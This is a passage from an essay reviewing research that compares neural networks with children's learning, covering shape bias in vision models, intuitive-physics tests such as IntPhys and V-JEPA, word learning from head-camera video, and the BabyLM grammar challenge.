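Two papers from 2026 continue in the same direction. *The Shape of Events* describes networks that came close to the human range after learning from a network trained on event-camera data, which record changes in brightness and so mostly edges. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reports a clear shift towards shape when language helps guide the training. It is no longer true that artificial networks in general prefer texture.

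The developmental result is the most useful here because it suggests a cause that might also operate in children. Limiting contrast mattered most, raising the shape bias to 73% on its own, compared with 41% for blurring alone. Faint contrasts mostly carry texture, so a learner that can't detect them has to rely on an object's larger outlines. The same altered pictures worked less well in random order. Lu and colleagues connect this with children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how parts fit together even after surgery. Still, these networks learned from labelled photographs (some versions used no labels), and no one can run the matching experiment on babies.

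### What the shape score leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without any improvement in the use of shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures with one that recognises 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. Real models can recognise shapes as rarely as the first one. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they named the shape in 4% of the original test pictures and the texture in 21%.

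The pictures may also have favoured shape for people and texture for networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the program spread the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat. A network that adds up evidence from the whole picture therefore received far more evidence for the elephant. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories. Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such pictures, and the participants agreed much less about the textures. Some people may have chosen the shape because they could not tell what the texture was.

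Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. When they smoothed away most of the texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy, so it can't have depended much on texture. When they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares, it kept 83%. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up small parts such as an eye or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62%. These results suggest that the older networks relied on small pieces of shape, and that people can recognise objects with much less of that information.

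None of these tests shows whether a network detects how an object's parts are arranged. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a network can tell them apart only by how the tiles are arranged. It gets credit only if it recognises both pictures, and guessing succeeds less than 2% of the time.

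Among 86 networks, the best came close to people and the worst scored almost nothing. Two transformers of the same size, with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, scored 24% and 78%. The first had learned from labelled photographs and the second from pictures paired with text. Training on repainted photographs, which had raised the shape bias so much, made little or no difference here. Lu and colleagues found something similar with shapes hidden in landscapes. A network trained on repainted photographs recognised 14% of them, against 36% for the network with simulated visual development. The large commercial models they tried, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, recognised 15% and 21%, though both are now old.

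Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside one of the better networks. The score collapsed when they limited each patch in the middle layers to using information from its nearest neighbours, but barely changed when they blocked those neighbours and left the distant ones. This network therefore recognises the wolf by relating distant parts of the picture. People also use the arrangement of parts, so there is a fair case that the best networks share a principle with human vision, but the experiment doesn't show that people relate the parts by the same steps.

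### The dispute over vision models

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the broadest criticism of this research in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). They did not deny that networks predict neurons and behaviour well, but argued that the pictures in the usual benchmarks leave too many explanations open. In ordinary photographs, things with the outline of an elephant also have the skin of an elephant. A network unit that responds to the skin will therefore predict a neuron that responds to the outline well, even though the two respond to different features. To separate them, researchers have to vary one feature at a time, as psychologists have done for a century.

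Bowers and colleagues argued that networks often fail on experiments of that kind. A good example is crowding. People find it hard to judge whether two short lines are aligned when a square surrounds them. Adding more squares on either side makes this easier rather than harder, apparently because people group the squares together and the lines stand out. In 2020 Adrien Doerig, Michael Herzog and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks do not show this effect and instead did worse when squares were added.

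Defenders answered in the same journal issue. James DiCarlo, Yamins and others complained that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model. They argued that the way to make progress is through public benchmarks, since anyone can add the psychological experiments to them and researchers can then run the same tests on every model. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that a neural network is more a language for stating theories than a single theory, so a failure counts against one combination of design, training data and task, and researchers can try another.

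In their reply, Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks will be important in modelling human vision and noted that nearly everyone now wanted more psychology in the tests. They still thought many claims of similarity were unjustified and that hype was partly to blame. They also defended other kinds of models, including ones that explain a single phenomenon well but can't take a photograph as input.

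Bowers and colleagues seem to be right that predicting brain data well doesn't show that a network works like the brain. Linsley's networks predicted IT activity fairly well, yet they responded to backgrounds and the neurons mostly didn't. Even some researchers who fit networks to brain data now treat a good prediction only as a check that the model works. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* takes this view because many different networks can fit the same recordings. The defenders also have a good point, since several failures that once seemed typical of networks have disappeared with different training. But networks can express any theory, so they don't explain object recognition until researchers commit to a particular theory and say in advance which results would refute it.

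In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) point out that scientists often don't know which features of human vision a model ought to have. If a network does not reproduce an optical illusion, it may be a poor model of human vision, or the illusion may come from an accident of biology that has little to do with recognising objects.

Networks do pass some controlled tests. Changing a picture to strengthen both the signal and the noise can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports the same effect in networks, apparently for the reason psychologists had proposed for people. The article also suggests that the pattern may come from the picture itself, in which case almost any system that classifies it would show the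 same pattern.

### Learning from a child's point of view

Most of these networks learned from photographs that someone had chosen, framed and often labelled, whereas a child sees everyday scenes from a moving viewpoint and hears adults talk about whatever they like. If a network could learn only from such selected photographs, its way of learning would be a poor candidate for a principle of human intelligence.

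Researchers can test this because a few families have let their children wear head-mounted cameras. The SAYCam recordings contain about 500 hours from three children, recorded for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months (*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, 2020). In *Grounded Language Acquisition through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's recordings.

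The researchers paired each thing an adult said with video frames from the same moment. One part of the network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same with the words. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words were paired and less alike when they were not. An adult might say "ball" when the frame shows a ball, a rug and a dog, and later when it shows a ball and a garden. The ball appears in both scenes, so the network gradually links the word to it. The researchers did not build in the assumption that the world contains objects or that words name them.

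In the test, the network received a word and four frames from the child's own videos and had to pick the frame that matched. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet scored only a little higher. Accuracy fell to about 35% on pictures the child had never seen, which showed objects on a white background. So the network had learned something about what the words mean, but much of it was tied to one family's home.

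The comparison between the network and a child is unfair because each had advantages the other lacked. The network's 61 hours of data amount to about five days at 12 waking hours a day, and the child had far more experience than that. The child could also choose where to look, pick things up and notice where a parent was looking. But people had written out the speech for the network as separate words, whereas an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. The network could also go over the same frames many times in any order.

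Later studies have removed some of these limits. Vong and Brenden Lake, in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), used automatic transcription to get about seven times as much data, and repeated the work with all three children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a network that saw the video only once, in the order the child experienced it, and still learned to match words with things. This addressed an important objection from critics, that children cannot shuffle and replay their past experiences.

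Matching words with objects is hard because adults often talk about things that are out of view, and when the right object is in the frame, so are many others. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, tested whether built-in knowledge would help. Their network divided each frame into candidate objects and followed them over a few seconds before matching them with words. Its accuracy on one test from the child's videos was 2.6 percentage points higher than the original network's. The gain is small, but the test only involves matching words with single frames, so built-in knowledge of this kind could still be useful to infants.

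The recordings are also getting larger. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses 863 hours from 31 children and compares networks trained on them with networks trained on adults' head-camera video and on instructional films. It notes that it is still unclear how robust the original result is. The 863 hours equal only about ten weeks of one child's waking life, and they are split across 31 different homes. If a network trained on them learns less than a two-year-old, the cause may be how it learns or how little it has seen. A success is easier to interpret. Vong's network learned some words without a built-in notion of an object or a name, so a child could in principle learn some first words that way too.

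## Expecting how objects behave

Months before their first words, babies seem to expect objects to behave in certain ways. They can't answer questions about it, so psychologists measure how long they look at different events. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies grew bored. They then placed a box in its path. In one version the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the other it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the second version, even though they had grown bored with that movement.

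In the *violation-of-expectation* method, psychologists show babies two scenes that differ, as far as possible, only in whether something impossible happens. They treat longer looking as a sign that the baby expected something else. Strictly, longer looking shows only that the baby can tell the scenes apart, and the baby might prefer the scene with more movement. Researchers try to rule this out by letting babies get used to the display first. Such studies have found that babies under a year old look longer when an object disappears behind a screen, jumps from one place to another or passes through a wall.

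### Core knowledge

Spelke explains these results with *core knowledge*, a small set of evolutionarily old systems for representing things like objects, places, numbers and other agents. On her view, babies expect from the start, or nearly so, that objects continue to exist. They don't learn this from examples, but later learning builds on it. In 1992 she and her colleagues reported that young infants expected a hidden object to move along an unbroken path and not to pass through other things. The same infants did not yet seem to expect an unsupported object to fall, or a moving one to keep going. Spelke concluded that development adds to a core that stays the same.

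But a four-month-old has been awake for roughly a thousand hours, which is enough time to learn something. Chicks allow a stricter test. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a single object, which the chicks came to follow as they would a mother. The chicks never saw one thing hide another. When the object later disappeared, they looked for it behind a screen large enough to hide it rather than one that was too small. So at least one kind of brain seems to have this kind of expectation without learning it from examples.

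### Growing up or scaling up

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that AI lacked a child's early grasp of objects and other people, which they called "start-up software". In their view, networks find patterns, while people build models of what causes what and can use them for new purposes. In one of their examples, a well-known network had 924 hours of practice at the video game *Frostbite*, while the person it was compared with had about two. The person could also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, but the network would need retraining.

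Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, extends this by contrasting "growing up" with "scaling up". A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet a mouse learns to handle objects without language or vast amounts of data. He thinks it can because brains are built from the beginning to model the world and to choose actions that serve their goals. AI companies instead scale up a simple method for learning patterns by adding data and computing power, and hope that models of the world will emerge. He thinks this approach is worth trying, but that it explains why language models can excel at hard tasks and then fail at easier ones.

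His alternative uses *probabilistic programs*, programs that include random choices. Each run produces one possible outcome, and many runs show how likely each outcome is. Suppose a block 10 cm wide rests on another of the same size and seems to stick out by 4 cm. If it sticks out by more than 5 cm, its centre has nothing beneath it and it topples. A viewer can't judge the position exactly, so the program shifts the block by a small random distance on every run. If those shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the block falls in about 16% of runs. A block that seems to stick out by 5 cm falls in half of the runs.

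Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum built a model of this kind for whole towers. It reconstructs a scene in three dimensions and runs it forward for a few moments in a rough physics simulator, like those in video games. It predicted very accurately whether people would judge a tower stable, although no one had trained it on towers. The same method predicted people's answers to a less familiar question, whether bumping a table would knock more red blocks or more yellow blocks onto the floor.

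A language model can extend this to scenes that people only read about. Tenenbaum and his colleagues used one to translate descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into code for the simulator, then averaged the results over a few translations and simulation runs. This method predicted people's judgements almost as well as the version that started from pictures. The language model only had to interpret the descriptions, because the simulation computed how the objects would behave.

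A later prototype writes a small new program for each situation. For example, someone might read the results of several canoe races and judge how strong one athlete is. The language model generates assumptions that could matter, such as that athletes differ in strength and stronger ones tend to try harder, and turns them into code. The program then calculates which levels of strength would make the results likely. If the reader learns that a rival had a stomach virus, the language model adds the illness to the program as another cause. The prototype's judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model on its own.

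Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary and concedes that human scientists wrote at least part of the code wherever the programs predict people well. No one has yet explained how the equivalent of that code would get into a person's head. Researchers also designed many of these tasks to test this kind of model, which gives such models an advantage over a general-purpose language model. The results are good evidence that adults imagine what will happen by something like simulation, but they don't show that babies are born able to do it.

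### Learning expectations from video

A network can learn some of these expectations without anyone building in the notion of an object. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA predicts a summary of the hidden part, whereas some networks predict the missing pixels and so have to try to get every leaf and ripple right. Its *encoder* turns video into lists of numbers, and its *predictor* uses the numbers for the visible part to predict the numbers for the hidden part.

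Because training adjusts both parts, the encoder could make prediction trivially easy by giving every video the same numbers. To prevent this, the engineers take the right answers from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights follow those of the first only slowly. The encoder can then leave out unpredictable details and keep what helps with prediction, which may include where the objects are.

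After training, the researchers gave V-JEPA the opening frames of a video and compared its prediction with the encoder's numbers for the frames that followed. They called the difference "surprise":

surprise = |p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + …

Here p stands for the predicted numbers and a for the actual ones. If the network predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 and the actual numbers are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, surprise is 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.7. The researchers averaged surprise over each video. They showed the network pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted it as right if the impossible one had the higher average.

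V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer animations. On two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel-lab, it scored 66% and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. A network that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks, and neither did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when asked which of the two videos broke the laws of physics. Size can't explain the language models' poor results, because both were much larger than V-JEPA and had learned from far more data.

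Garrido and colleagues concluded that a general way of learning is enough, without building in core knowledge. Changing the details of training often made little difference. For example, hiding small random pieces of video instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5 points. V-JEPA still did well after learning from 1,289 hours of video, about as long as a five-month-old has been awake. With just 128 hours, it was right more than 70% of the time. However, training always ran through the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it must have repeated those 128 hours about 2,000 times, which no baby experiences.

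The network's strengths are also nearly the reverse of those Spelke reported in young infants. One version of V-JEPA scored 98% on a test of whether unsupported objects fall, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It scored 75% on a related test of gravity. But it did no better than an untrained network on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that this is because the training videos contained too few collisions, or because the network received too few frames per second to capture them. The tests for babies and networks aren't identical, but the difference in results is some evidence that V-JEPA and babies acquire their expectations differently.

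### A harder test

Some of the same researchers soon made a harder version of the test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,416 realistic videos, made with a modern game engine, with shadows, varied backgrounds and sometimes a moving camera. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle on it. If the obstacle is there, the ball should hit it and change course; otherwise it should roll straight on. The same movement is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a network can't succeed just by learning that some movements look odd.

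| Model | How it works | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos-4B | Predicts a compressed version of the picture | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| V-JEPA | Predicts its own learned summary | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicts its own learned summary | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers questions about the video | 56.4% | 55.6% |

People scored 96.4% on the new test, while every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The true gap may be even wider, since Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several runs. Limited memory could explain part of the gap. The new videos last about ten seconds and hide objects for longer, whereas V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds at a time. If a ball was last visible before that span, the model can't detect that the ball should still be there, whatever it has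 learned about how objects behave. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

The harder test also casts doubt on the earlier comparison with people. On the original IntPhys, people picked the wrong video in 30% of pairs about whether objects move along unbroken paths, while V-JEPA almost never did. Those adults probably knew that a ball can't jump through space but had trouble seeing what happened in the crude animations.

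More video of the same kind may not be enough to teach a network how objects behave. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested a V-JEPA network trained on recordings from children's head cameras. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, and another version trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%. The researchers suspect that children learn partly by moving and seeing the effects of their actions, which these recordings don't capture.

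### Judging towers as people do

Multimodal language models have also struggled with the towers that inspired the simulation models. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on photographs of stacked wooden blocks. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus could name the blocks' colours but were only slightly better than chance at judging whether a tower was stable. People were right just 65.6% of the time, so whether the models misjudged the same towers is more interesting than how many they misjudged. Only GPT-4V's answers were related to people's, and they explained about 7% of the variation in human judgements. The average human answer explained 35% of the variation in individual people's judgements.

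In *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), extra training on physics problems (fine-tuning) raised models' scores on those problems and could bring their answers closer to people's. The improvement did not carry over reliably to pictures that looked different.

The models in the tower study are now old, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 258 psychology experiments to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They measured how well each model's average answers tracked people's, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with pictures and 0.43 with video, while comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave 0.92 or more in every format. Newer and larger models came closer to people, but they improved much more slowly at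 this than at mathematics and programming.

These experiments cover moral judgement, social reasoning and much else besides physics, so they can't show how well current models understand objects. They also measure agreement with people and not correctness, so a model that judged towers better than people do would lose points. Still, if language models had come to rely on the same models of the world as people, one would expect a closer match by now. (Tenenbaum is one of the project's two senior researchers.)

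### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

A network can also predict very well without learning what lies behind the things it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where each planet would be next so accurately that it accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too, but Isaac Newton found the law of force that explains them:

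F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

The force F grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance r between them. To see if the network had learned a similar rule, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces, then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. The program produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found Newton's law every time.

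Part of this test was perhaps unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so tracking it would have helped the network little. But distance matters a great deal to an orbit, and several of the formulas left that out too. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, where a network learned little more about the board than it needed for its task. Their networks nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers fine-tuned one to report the whole board, it often got the board wrong while still getting the legal moves right.

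This doesn't show that networks differ from people in everyday physics, since people don't need Newton's law to catch a ball, but it does make V-JEPA's 98% harder to interpret. A network could reach that score by learning what usually happens in short, simple scenes, without learning anything as general as the idea that objects persist. The steep drop on IntPhys 2 fits that explanation, but a lack of memory could also explain it.

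### Is built-in knowledge necessary?

Core knowledge is necessary only if no learner could acquire these expectations without it. V-JEPA is a counterexample for simple scenes, since it started with random weights and no concept of an object. Its failures on harder scenes don't show that core knowledge is necessary, because limited memory, unsuitable data and the inability to act could each explain them. V-JEPA's success also doesn't show that babies learn this way. Evolution can supply an expectation that a network has to learn from data, as it does in the chicks.

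The evidence supports built-in models of objects as one good way to learn from little data, but not the only way. An inductive bias doesn't have to be knowledge about objects. V-JEPA's bias comes partly from predicting a summary instead of pixels. This favours whatever stays predictable from one moment to the next, and solid objects are among the most predictable things in a video. We don't yet know whether babies rely on a similar bias, on Spelke's core knowledge or on both. If they start with core knowledge, then evolution supplied part of what Bengio calls intuitive knowledge, and people don't learn all of it from examples.

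## Learning grammar from text

Bengio's other example was the skillful use of language, where the argument over built-in knowledge is older than the one about infants and objects. Any adult speaker of English can hear that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong, although many could not explain why. The verb has to agree with its subject, "keys", rather than with the nearer noun, "cabinet". Children learn this without lessons, and language models learn it from a training task that makes no mention of subjects or verbs.

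### Predicting the next word

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and the model has received the first five words. Early in training it might give "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" a probability of 0.2, and spread the rest over other words. Its loss depends only on the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next:

loss = −ln P(next word)

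Here the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If the probability of "are" were 0.9, the loss would be 0.11, and if it were 1, the loss would be 0.

A model could get most verbs right with a crude rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. Suppose the rule is right in nine sentences out of ten, and the only choice is between "is" and "are". A model that uses only this rule gets the lowest average loss by giving the verb form that matches the nearest noun a probability of 0.9. Its loss is then 0.11 in nine of the sentences and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 in the tenth, or 0.33 on average. Sentences like the one about the keys, where the rule fails, make up a tenth of the text but cause 71% of the loss. A model that tracks the subject can bring the average close to zero, so training favours any change in the weights that helps the model track the subject.

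A model has much less pressure to learn to find the subject when sentences with a misleading nearest noun are rare. If the nearest noun is misleading only once in a thousand sentences, a model that relies on it can get its average loss down to 0.008, so it has almost nothing to gain by finding the subject. The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a similar problem about children decades earlier.

### The poverty of the stimulus

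The standard example is how English forms questions. "The boy is hungry" becomes "Is the boy hungry?" A child who hears many such pairs could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. Both rules work for short sentences. But for "The boy who is reading is hungry", the first-"is" rule produces "Is the boy who reading is hungry?", while the main-clause rule produces the correct "Is the boy who is reading hungry?" To apply the correct rule, a speaker must treat "the boy who is reading" as a single unit, which linguists call a *constituent*.

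In 1965, Chomsky built a general argument on cases like this. He argued that what children hear fits infinitely many grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the same complex rules (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*). He concluded that children can't learn these rules from examples alone and must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. He called these constraints Universal Grammar, and the argument became known as the *poverty of the stimulus*.

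Every learner needs some inductive bias, so few people would deny that something besides the data guides children. They disagree about whether this bias is inborn and specific to language. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got three- to five-year-olds to ask questions like the one about the hungry boy. The children made many mistakes, but they never said anything like "Is the boy who reading is hungry?" In 2002, however, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued that linguists had not shown that children hardly ever hear the sentences that would reveal the correct rule.

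### The argument over language models

In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", and so can't explain why people learn only certain kinds. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in a paper that year that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach. He wrote that they learn grammar purely from statistical relations between words, which some linguists had said could not be done.

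Piantadosi has a point against the claim that no learner without built-in grammar could get grammar from text. But Chomsky's argument is about what a child can learn from the language it hears, which is far less than the large part of the internet a model is trained on. Kodner, Payne and Heinz made this one of their main objections to Piantadosi. They also compared language models to aeroplanes, which tell us little about how birds fly. Birds and aeroplanes do, however, both stay up by moving wings through air, and Bengio's hypothesis requires only a shared principle of that sort.

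Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied to Piantadosi that language models are poor theories of human language. One of his reasons is that people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical separately from whether it is likely, whereas a language model produces only probabilities. Leivada, Montero and colleagues tested this on eight models in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025). They took ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and replaced the ending with "water cold", which is ungrammatical, "cold tears", which is strange, or "cold laptops", which makes no sense. The models gave the ungrammatical and strange endings about the same probability, and the nonsensical endings a lower one.

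A low probability does not by itself mark a sentence as ungrammatical, because a good predictor of text also has to take meaning into account. A model could have learned the rules of word order and still assign a lower probability to the grammatical "a glass of laptops" than to the ungrammatical "a glass of water cold."

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took a more moderate position than Piantadosi in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted in 2025. They argue that language models can help linguists study the structure, processing and learning of language, and that the models' inductive biases partly match how languages work. For instance, words that help predict each other tend to be close together in human languages, and language models learn text with this pattern more easily.

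In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) reject all of this. They argue that human language is a system inside the mind that builds nested structures of thought, which people may or may not put into words, whereas language models only analyse "flattened" strings of words. They also point out that children go through stages of using structures that no adult around them uses. They see nothing similar in how models learn.

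The point about strings is weak, because a child also receives sentences as one sound after another. The structure that a learner builds from the string matters more, and the form of the input does not determine it. Their claim about stages would be better evidence, since it concerns the course of learning, but they offer no measurements of how a model's errors change during training.

### How much children hear

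Children have heard about 50 million words by age five, when their grammar is largely like an adult's, according to the studies that Bazin and colleagues cite. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025) puts the total by age 13 at probably under 100 million. Both estimates are rough, and they aren't quite consistent. Current language models train on more than 10 trillion words (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025, *BabyBabelLM*). That is at least 100,000 times as many as a child has heard by 13.

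For grammar alone, the ratio exaggerates the difference. Those trillions of words also teach a model facts, programming and dozens of languages, and models seem to learn much of their grammar from the first few million words. Children also get more than words, since they can see what people are talking about and notice how others respond to what they say. A fairer comparison would give both learners about the same amount of language and test only their grammar.

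### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on a limited amount of text, 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers provide a mixture of conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but teams can use other text if they stay within the limit. The first two editions let teams train on the same text any number of times. Later editions allow ten passes, so a model in the larger track can still process a billion words in total.

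The most common test is BLiMP, which consists of 67,000 *minimal pairs*. These are pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Because the two sentences mean nearly the same thing, the comparison largely avoids the problem with the glass of laptops. But Leivada and colleagues think researchers can't infer knowledge of grammar from differences in probability alone.

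| Who or what judged the pairs | Words of training text | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | – | about 90% |
| People's combined judgement | – | 96% |

These are the best scores that Bazin and colleagues found in their review of the challenge and related studies. The human figures come from 20 adults, who each judged 335 pairs. GPT-BERT won the 2024 challenge, partly because of how it trains. It predicts the next word, but it also fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas a listener hasn't yet heard the rest of the sentence. GPT-2, an older OpenAI design that researchers train from scratch for these experiments, only predicts the next word. It scored 11 points lower, which is a large gap when the best score is 86%.

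BLiMP is a fairly easy test because it mostly covers rules that turn up in almost any text, while the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare sentences. PoSH-Bench, which Xiulin Yang and colleagues released in 2026, concentrates on these rare sentences. One of its topics is the contraction "wanna". English speakers accept "Who do you wanna meet?" but not "Who do you wanna meet Sam?", even though "Who do you want to meet Sam?" is fine. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words got 65% of PoSH-Bench right. On questions like the one about the hungry boy, it did barely better than guessing, and increasing the training text to 50 million words did not help.

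A five-year-old has heard about fifty million words. The children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment were five or younger, and they avoided the error that the first-"is" rule predicts. Earlier networks had done no better with more realistic input. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network only on transcripts of conversations with children, and both failed to form questions by the main-clause rule. Children and these networks therefore learn different grammars from similar amounts of language, which is hard to explain if the networks learn as children do. This doesn't show that children need Universal Grammar, since another design of network might succeed, or understanding what the speaker means might help the children.

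### Patterns that small models do learn

Rozner and colleagues report more encouraging results for eight models from the 2024 challenge. They looked at *constructions*, which are patterns that combine a form with a meaning. "It was so big that it fell over" and "I was so certain that I saw you" look the same on the surface. In the first sentence, the size causes the fall, and removing "so" makes the sentence ungrammatical. The second has no such causal link, and "so" can be left out.

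The researchers hid the word "so" and measured how much probability each model gave it. A model that has learned the difference should give "so" a higher probability in the causal sentences. Given a randomly chosen sentence of each kind, the version of GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words ranked the pair correctly 93.5% of the time, and the version trained on 10 million words did 85% of the time. RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words, scored 99%.

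They also tested the pattern in "day after day", where the same noun has to appear on both sides. In phrases that did not occur in its training text, the larger-track GPT-BERT assigned the missing noun an average probability of 81%, so it had learned a general pattern rather than memorised the phrases. The version trained on 10 million words assigned it only 18%, so the extra data made a large difference. Idioms were harder, and the same GPT-BERT that did so well on "so" was barely better than guessing at telling figurative uses of a phrase from literal ones. People also learn many idioms late, so this failure is at least consistent with how people learn.

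These models could see the text on both sides of the gap, so the results don't carry over directly to next-word prediction. But they suggest that as many words as a child encounters contain enough information to learn quite subtle patterns, at least for a network that can go over the words many times. On this evidence, learning by prediction could plausibly account for a good deal of a child's grammar, though the trouble with questions suggests that it doesn't account for all of it.

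### From small models to infants

In their September 2026 retrospective, Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results don't show that language models have refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument, because consistently high scores still take far more text than any child hears. They also conclude that the results don't prove the need for Universal Grammar.

They support the first conclusion with a separate test of inductive bias. A model learns a task from examples that fit both a superficial rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Researchers then test it on examples where the two rules give different answers. The winner of the larger track in the first challenge leaned slightly towards grammatical rules. Most of the other entries, including the winner of the 10-million-word track, leaned towards superficial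 ones.

Bazin and colleagues' other main argument is less convincing. They reason that if these networks learned as infants do, more childlike input should affect how well they learn. Networks trained on conversations with children got the same score on BLiMP as networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, and putting simple texts before complicated ones did not reliably help, so they conclude that networks and infants must work differently. But nobody has shown that infants need childlike input. They also mention the Tsimane, a people of lowland Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. If children can learn from either kind of input, then networks' ability to do the same is not evidence that they learn differently.

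Nearly all of these results are for English, but the field is spreading to other languages. Jumelet and colleagues collected child-appropriate text in 45 languages, although only nine have the equivalent of 100 million English words. In 2026, 18 teams entered a Chinese version of the challenge (Song, Qian and colleagues, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026). Teams could use up to 102 million words of text and train on it any number of times. The overall winner went through its text 60 times, for a total of more than five billion words. The highest score for language understanding was 61 out of 100, compared with 66 for a standard Chinese model trained on much more text. This score combines grammar with tasks such as sorting news headlines, so it can't be compared with the BLiMP figures.

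### Languages that people could not learn

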